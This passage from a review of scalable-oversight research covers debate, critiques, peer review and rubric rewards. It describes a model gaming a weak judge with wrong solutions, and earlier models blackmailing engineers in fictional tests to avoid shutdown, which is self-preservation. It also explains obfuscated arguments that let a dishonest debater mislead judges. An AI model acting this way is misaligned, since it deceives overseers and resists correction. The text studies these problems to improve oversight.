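The model's critiques may have added little because the same model had written the answers. Wen and colleagues also ran tests without people, using a medium-sized Qwen2.5 model on questions that were difficult for it. When the model critiqued two correct answers, it chose the correct answer 98% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the correct answer only 1% of the time, and when only one was wrong, it did little better than chance. A person who reads two critiques like these will mostly see the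 original mistakes repeated. The same problem appears in the second-judge calculation, where a reviewer who shares the first judge's blind spots corrects few errors.

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment with them, or repeated the part with human-written critiques.

### Rating the critique itself

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had people judge critiques without having to settle the original question. They collected arguments about philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer, along with 951 critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether its claims were correct, how successful its attack was and how central the point it attacked was to the argument.

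One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so raters who judged them only by that conclusion would have scored them about the same.

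To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two others rate some of them. The raters then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences. They were to change a rating only if they had learned something about the argument, never just because others disagreed. On a combined measure, the raters' first scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. Large disagreements remained in only three cases.

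Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters read the argument or the critique differently, or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Some raters had misjudged what share of a critique's claims were correct. After the discussion, raters generally agreed about how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. Judging a critique therefore seems easier than settling the question behind it, at least for these raters.

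This is good evidence that level-2 judgements can be consistent, but the conditions were very favourable. The raters were experts with a detailed rubric, and most had helped to build the dataset. They spent 5 to 15 minutes rating a short critique, then discussed their differences for hours. They may also have agreed after discussion because someone argued persuasively, and most of these questions have no answer key to rule that out.

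Rechecking one's own ratings may give some of the benefit of meetings with less effort. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, and her distance from the group's eventual average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. She had AI models' ratings to compare with, but thought most of the improvement came from rechecking.

### Bringing a dispute down to one point

AI models can also write critiques to help people judge an answer. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024. But the models also invented flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so better critics alone may not make supervision easier.

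If a critic can invent flaws, it helps if someone else has a reason to show that they aren't real. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to find the other's mistakes.

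Suppose a company has about a million receipts, too many for a judge to add up, and two debaters disagree about the total. The rules can require the first debater to give a total for each half of the receipts. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong or the two don't add up to it. The second debater points to the wrong half, the first splits it again, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge can settle the dispute by looking at it, without understanding the rest of the accounts.

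In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time.

Debate could also avoid Shah's objection. The judge gives no general advice and doesn't have to imagine cases, because the debaters provide a concrete one. But somebody still has to decide that the last point settles the whole dispute, which is a level-2 judgement about the procedure.

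*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes 2020 experiments on debate with human debaters, human judges and physics problems. Some of the difficulties concerned reasoning more than facts. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that were misleading when taken together, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything claimed in it. The honest debater could steer the debate towards this question and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion. Debaters could then break an objection to the other side's reasoning into parts, as they did with other questions. Ought's judges of film reviews had lacked this kind of help.

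Dishonest debaters also used vague words and decided later what they had meant. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate. In the human experiments, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

Online workers were also poor judges, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves.

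### Flaws that nobody can find

In the receipts example, the second debater always knew which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which the opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the simplest case, a dishonest debater who wants to defend a false claim F picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The dishonest debater can split each of the two claims in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the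 time.

An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical. Every claim in it would be true, but the dishonest debater could still insist that it contains a mistake. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed but can't say where the flaw is.

Another example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built by multiplying two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either. An opponent who could always tell which claim was false could find the factors, which is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust any argument that depends on it. But for every physics problem they had been studying, they could also construct flawed arguments without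 such a warning sign. The honest arguments were no simpler, and two of them had around 30 points each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single point to favour the honest side.

The same problem arises when an AI system reaches an answer through short reasoning that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the same reasoning, in steps people can judge, may be far too long for the system to write out. A debate has to explore one path through the longer version, and the debaters may not know which path leads to the mistake.

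One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was of this deceptive kind. This would be a level-2 dispute because it concerns how much to trust an argument with no known flaw. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may correctly sense, from having solved hundreds of problems, that a certain approach will make a problem messy, but the judge can't check that feeling step by step. Debate can turn a level-2 dispute into a concrete question only if the reasons behind it can be broken down into steps.

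Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can make an argument trustworthy only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or sturdy enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions fit neither description. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate intended to reduce the problem.

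### Whether debates help judges

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read arguments for a right and a wrong answer before choosing between them, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate. Later results were more positive, mostly when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from the evidence debaters supplied rather than from better judgement of the reasoning.

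Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy is easy to beat because an adviser who has to defend a wrong answer misleads judges more than one who can choose which answer to defend.

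Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy, without access to the sources. The paper reports that debate helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They then chose between two more specific statements on the subject. People in the debate group chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

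The debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who had a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly helped, but people may still have done no better than guessing, which gives 50% with two statements to choose from. About 90 people took part in this version, so their true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. Some of the gain may have come from people giving up a mistaken belief without becoming able to recognise the right answer.

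Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss their verdicts in small groups after reading the debate, which is level 2 work because they were examining each other's verdicts. In these groups, the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Combining independent verdicts in a vote, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3%. As in the critique experiments, a vote did about as well as an extra level of judgement. The discussions lasted at most ten minutes, which may be too short for the kind of progress that Cooper and colleagues' raters made in several hours.

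Confidence was more useful. Of the participants who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raters' confidence can therefore help identify verdicts that need another look, even for written arguments, which are much more complicated than the dots and stripes used in the confidence experiments.

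### Checking a critic or taking its word

In experiments with AI judges, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

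Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and these judges were not people. But human judges also have to choose between checking a critique and trusting it. A developer could test whether raters check by adding invented faults to some critiques and counting how many the raters accept. This would measure level-2 judgement much more directly than asking raters to answer the original question.

Training makes the problem harder because critics learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. When the model was also trained to criticise solutions, the judge stayed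 reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. They capped critiques at 150 words, although this also prevents the critic from making some good points in full.

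The cap has the same purpose as the advice "discount my ratings of long answers". It corrects a bias in how a judge reads critiques, so it is a level-2 correction made by people, and it improved the training. The researchers chose it after seeing how a particular judge failed, so it is evidence that people can correct a judging process once they see it go wrong. We can't tell from this whether they could have given the right advice beforehand.

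## Reviews of reviews

Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers to the mathematics problems, so they could tell that their judge was failing. Institutions that assess reasoning seldom have an answer key, so they have people check one another's judgements. The best measurements of how well this works come from scientific peer review, especially at large machine-learning conferences. A submitted paper is level 0. Several reviewers assess it at level 1, partly by looking for faults in its reasoning, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Anyone who rates a review is working at level 2.

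### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how far reviewers agree about papers, which is useful background for asking how well people judge reviews. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference and sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They describe this test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of both.

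The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (25.9%) and 203 of 882 in 2021 (23.0%). These rates look low mainly because committees reject most papers. If both committees in 2021 had accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. If the conference had rerun its review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

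The 23.0% may slightly understate the disagreement, because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, before either committee had decided. Both committees would probably have rejected many of these papers, but without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

Some of the disagreements were trivial. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated neighbouring verdicts on borderline papers as the same, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. One committee also flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Reviewers were often unsure what deserved a flag, so they did not always raise the same concerns even when judging a concrete case.

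Further discussion made little difference to how closely the two committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had conferred.

After the decisions, the chairs of committees that had disagreed could read each other's reviews and so judge at level 2. When surveyed, 48% called the paper borderline, 45% stood by their own committee and 7% thought the other committee was right. Every disputed paper had a chair on each side, so impartial chairs should have sided with the other committee about as often as with their own. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 papers and rarely reached both sides, so the chairs who answered may have been the more careful ones. Even so, they sided with their own committee more than six times as often as with the other, which suggests that people find it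 hard to judge a rival assessment fairly once they have made their own.

### How people rate reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, studied level 2 directly at NeurIPS 2022. They had 7,740 volunteers rate 9,870 reviews from 1 (very low) to 7 (exceptional). The volunteers were the papers' authors, fellow reviewers, meta-reviewers (also called area chairs) and outsiders who knew the subject. The volunteers also rated whether each review showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its claims and gave constructive advice.

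In a randomised test, the researchers padded ten reviews by repeating headings and summaries, copying in parts of the paper's abstract and spelling out answers the reviewer had given to multiple-choice questions. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any useful content. Then 458 outsiders each rated either an original review or a padded one. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an original 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

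Padding raised ratings for coverage the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may be fair, because the form defined coverage partly as commenting on soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding restated the reviewer's scores for these in words. But padding also raised ratings for understanding by 0.25 and for well-supported claims by 0.31, which filler should not have affected. Even meta-reviewers, who assess reviews as part of their job, rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher overall.

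The tenant's rater who says "discount my ratings of long answers" is therefore describing a bias that people also have at level 2. Simply penalising length would be a poor remedy, because a careful review often needs more words. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which papers with longer reviews later received more citations. They give no comparable figure for padded papers, so this test doesn't show whether the bias is stronger at level 2 than at level 1.

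Authors were influenced even more by whether a review favoured their paper. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs in which the same author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. Paired reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. The authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. This resembles outcome bias, except that authors have a stake in the verdict. Authors may sometimes notice misreadings that others miss, but this would explain the gap only if those misreadings were concentrated in unfavourable reviews. Developers who ask users to rate criticism of the users' own work should expect the same problem.

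To measure disagreement, the researchers took two people who had both rated the same two reviews and checked whether they ranked them in opposite orders. They also estimated miscalibration, meaning that some raters are consistently harsh and others lenient. Their model treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the review + rater's leniency + remaining noise

"Quality" here means only what raters tend to agree on. The table compares the results with those for papers, which come from different years of NeurIPS.

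| Measure | Reviews of papers | Reviews of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings, ignoring ties (50% by chance) | 25–30% | 28–32% |
| Variance in leniency, relative to variance in quality | 0.19 | 0.43–0.46 (authors: 0.78) |
| Variance from remaining noise, relative to variance in quality | 1.01 | 1.47 |
| Average distance from a shared way of weighing the criteria, on a 7-point scale | 0.40 | 0.45 |

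Disagreement was only slightly higher at level 2, and people differed about as much in how they weighed the criteria. The study's summary also describes miscalibration as similar at the two levels, but the estimate for reviews is more than twice that for papers. The variance in quality was almost identical after conversion to the same scale, so the gap isn't because reviews are more alike in quality.

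These estimates imply that quality accounts for about 45% of the variance in individual scores for papers, since 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.01) is 0.45. Quality accounts for about 34% of the variance in fellow reviewers' scores of reviews. An average of three scores for a paper would then be about as reliable as an average of five scores for a review.

So people did only somewhat worse at level 2. The comparison mixes different years and groups of people, which weakens its support for Shah's suspicion. The raters were also volunteers whose ratings had no consequences. If a reviewer's reputation depended on the rating, raters might take more care, or they might have more reason to be dishonest.

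### Giving reviewers feedback

Even noisy level-2 judgements could be useful if they help reviewers improve. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Their system used several copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to comment on vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks in reviews. The researchers chose these faults from conference guidelines and known complaints about lazy reviewing, so the model applied standards that people had set.

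The researchers selected about half of the reviews at random to receive comments, which reviewers could ignore. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Some selected reviews received no comments, mostly because the system found nothing to improve, and the 26.6% figure excludes them. Even if reviewers revised none of them, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, so the comments led to more revision.

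Two AI researchers then compared original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose reviewers had acted on more than 60% of the comments, so the result is weak evidence about less thorough revisions. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average. Length probably doesn't explain the whole preference, since nearly 500 words of filler produced only a 64% advantage in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment. But the comparison isn't exact, because the raters in that experiment saw one version and the ICLR raters saw both.

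Two published examples show how much the revisions varied. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the system pointed to Llama 2 results in the paper, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors, but the reviewer's opinion of the paper may not have changed.

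The comments don't seem to have changed many verdicts. Reviewers' scores changed by about the same amount on average with and without them. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues had told the system to point out a misunderstanding only if it could quote a passage from the paper that proved it, so it rarely pointed one out. The experiment shows that people will use feedback on how they express a judgement, but provides much less evidence about whether feedback can correct a mistaken one.

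### Judging research proposals

Peer reviewers usually assess finished work. Judging a proposal is harder because there are no results yet, and AI companies would like models to help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences about AI safety proposals. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. For each question, four of the researchers judged the proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

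Examining a partner's reasons is level-2 work, and the experiment is a good test of whether it helps. Baig and colleagues compared partners' preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard their discussion, rather than checking whether partners had come to agree with each other. The table shows how often members of one pair agreed with members of the other about proposals for the same question. Chance agreement is 50%.

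| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion clearly beat chance. Their 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be luck. The result supports using confidence to choose which judgements to trust, but it is weak evidence that discussion improved them.

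For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. Limiting how often each proposal could appear left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others clearly beat chance.

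The 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone found them easy to separate, so it doesn't show how often researchers agree about proposals in general. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, and four proposals appeared ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, the researchers' figure was about 70% and Fable 5's was 62%. This reduced the gap from 17 points to 8, which is too small to establish a difference with so few pairs. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

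Newer models didn't reliably do better. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, agreed with the labels 51% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, agreed 56%. Neither score is clearly different from chance.

Some of the models' errors came from disregarding level-2 guidance. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to judge a proposal on its merits instead of how well it answered the question, but the models often favoured the better answer anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that removing a distraction can work better than telling a judge to ignore it.

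### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record what a researcher preferred and not which project would have been more valuable. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each have a probability a of choosing it, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% is consistent with an accuracy of either a = 0.87 or a = 0.13, so agreement alone can't distinguish good judges from consistently bad ones. We can reasonably assume that experienced researchers do better than chance. It is less safe to assume that their errors are independent, because all ten came from one fellowship programme or one research centre and may follow the same fashions. If they make many of the same mistakes, they could agree 77% of the time and still be right only half the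 time. A model with better judgement would then lose points wherever it avoided their mistakes. Even Fable 5 disagreed with the labels about 40% of the time, and agreement scores can't show whether the model or the label was right in those cases.

The recorded discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A partner can correct such mistakes by pointing to the text or the earlier paper. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments might settle those disagreements. But in 21%, they weighted or combined importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and there may be no right way to do that.

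Peer review has the same mixture of error and differing values. Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half the variation in recommendations in the 2014 experiment to subjective opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that even co-authors, who know their papers better than any reviewer does, disagree about a third of the time over which of their joint papers is better. When two people disagree about a review, there is seldom an independent fact that shows who is right. One may have overlooked something, as Shah would expect, or they may value different things, and we can't tell which by observing peer review in practice.

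Researchers can test ratings of reviews by planting errors in the work being reviewed. In a 1998 experiment described by Goldberg and colleagues, Callaham and colleagues invented a medical manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and had editors rate the reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer had found. This is modest but valuable evidence that ratings of reviews reflect real differences in quality. The experiment counted only planted flaws, though, and a reviewer can also be useful by noticing something nobody expected.

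Experimental results can sometimes provide the answer instead. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight machine-learning research tasks and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In this test, a model that disagrees with experts does better whenever its experiments work better. But Sherburn chose the problems in advance, while the researchers in *TASTE* had to judge which problems were worth pursuing. To score their preferences by results, someone would have to carry out all 50 proposals in *TASTE*, each about four months' work for two people, and then judge which findings mattered most.

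## Written principles and rubrics in AI training

When an AI model judges outputs during training, people write the principles or scoring rubrics it uses. Developers therefore already train models on level-2 feedback.

### From a rubric item to a reward

Many requests have no single correct answer that a program could check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) attaches a list of weighted yes-or-no items to each such request. For the tenant who wanted a shorter letter, a developer might write three items: the letter still asks for the boiler repair by Friday (weight 5), it is about half as long (weight 3), and it adds a threat the tenant never made (weight −2).

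The remaining steps can run without the developer. The model writes several letters, and an AI judge answers yes or no to every item for each letter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that turns these answers into a reward. Ignoring minus signs, a letter earns the weight of each good property it has and each bad property it avoids, and the formula divides this sum by the total of all the weights. The letter that lost its request earns 0 for the first item, 3 for the second and 2 for the third, so its reward is 5/10.

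| Letter | Asks for the repair (5) | Half as long (3) | Adds a threat (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the original | No | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Original with a few words cut | Yes | No | No | 0.7 |
| Half as long, request kept | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| Half as long, request kept, threat to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning then makes letters like the third one more likely. If the developer had forgotten the item about the repair, the first letter would have scored 5/5. The judge would have applied the rubric correctly, and the model would have learned to drop the request. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people often leave out items like this.

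A complete rubric can still fail if the judge doesn't follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a direct test of this on 1,000 conversations about health. The researchers reversed the meaning of each criterion and left the conversation and the answer unchanged, so a judge that applied the criterion should always have reversed its verdict. Two families of open models, Gemma and Llama, did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain rates this low.

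A judge can also change the weights without anyone intending it. Some judges score each item from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. Suppose two items have equal weight. On the first, the judge gives 0.95 when an answer meets the item and 0.05 when it doesn't. On the second, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first item then adds 4.5 times as much reward as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem in judges that correctly separate good answers from bad ones on every item.

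Clearer wording may not bring AI judges closer to human verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor with no human verdicts to work from split rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and clarified wording that had led AI judges to different verdicts. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. They had settled on a common reading of the rubric, which might not be the one its writers intended.

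### Constitutions

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which used a short list of general principles instead of a rubric for each request. A model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices replaced many human judgements in training a reward model.

General principles leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), an earlier version of Claude picked the most relevant principle at each turn of a conversation with a parent whose child didn't want to take prescribed Ritalin. At one point it picked a principle that favours the answer "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". A judge could use that principle to defend either taking the drug or refusing it.

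Anthropic's current constitution, which gives reasons as well as rules, has a larger role in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to rank possible answers, much as in 2022, and also to write training material that helps models understand it.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, training on very similar scenarios greatly reduced the blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably did improve alignment, even though this material was nothing like the tests. Examples of good behaviour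 alone were often not enough, and teaching the model to explain its choices worked better.

This is encouraging for level-2 feedback, because principles and reasons carried over to situations that the training examples didn't cover. But the experiments tested how well a model learns principles, not whether people had written the right ones, so a mistaken principle might carry over just as well.

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, and has published a way to check whether written rules lead to the verdicts people intended. Guo and Wolfe (2026) use it to test models in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, but it would work equally well for a training rubric. In one of their 596 test prompts, a developer tells a chatbot to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from. A rater who thought only about the user might prefer three. The rubric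 accepts only one haiku, because the Model Spec gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's.

To check such a rubric, people label invented answers as compliant or not, and OpenAI tests whether grading with the rubric produces the same labels. When it doesn't, reviewers consider whether the rubric is wrong, the AI grader misread it, or the person gave the wrong label. The grader also has the full Model Spec, which in theory should be enough, but Guo and Wolfe found that it graded more accurately with a short rubric for each prompt, so even a capable model benefits from being told how a general rule applies to the case.

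### Criteria that change during grading

OpenAI's labellers start with an existing rule, whereas *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied people working out their own. Nine people who build products with language models spent up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen. The standard task was to check a model's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to list up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names.

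EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several automatic checks for each criterion. Participants marked some of the lists good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad list, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those where most entries were proper nouns.

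Two participants interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a check that tested only for the hash sign, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and a short task, and the researchers didn't test whether the later criteria were better. One participant twice gave a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have got used to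 the model's mistakes. If raters get used to mistakes during training, they will hold a poor model to a lower standard.

Two other studies from 2024 also found that people revised their criteria. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, 15 experienced evaluators at one company used a similar tool, and their most common change was to make a criterion more specific. One user told the AI judge to review each summary independently of the others, apparently because the judge seemed to be comparing them.

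*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria people set before and after seeing outputs. Experts revised their criteria after seeing outputs, even when they had first written them from their own knowledge of the subject. The study raises the possibility that they were fitting their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, and that AI models may do the same. People who see the same outputs also tend to revise their criteria in the same direction, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the criteria improved. A better test would apply the old and new criteria to fresh outputs and compare both sets of verdicts with careful judgements of each output.

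### Which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues asked members of the public to compare the standards themselves. Their 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three divisive questions, such as what a Christian girl thinking about having an abortion should do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed them about choices in their own lives, then summarised what they thought an answer should take into account. The researchers call each summary a value.

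Participants then read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. In one, a person who relied on discipline comes to see curiosity as a better route to achievement. For each story, participants said whether the person had become wiser. This was at least a level-2 judgement, because they were comparing standards for answers, not the answers themselves.

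When a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context, the researchers recorded a link between the two. This produced 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop where the votes were circular. The researchers also showed participants their own value placed between one that others had called wiser and one that others had called less wise. Eighty-nine percent thought the placement was fair, even on divisive questions like abortion.

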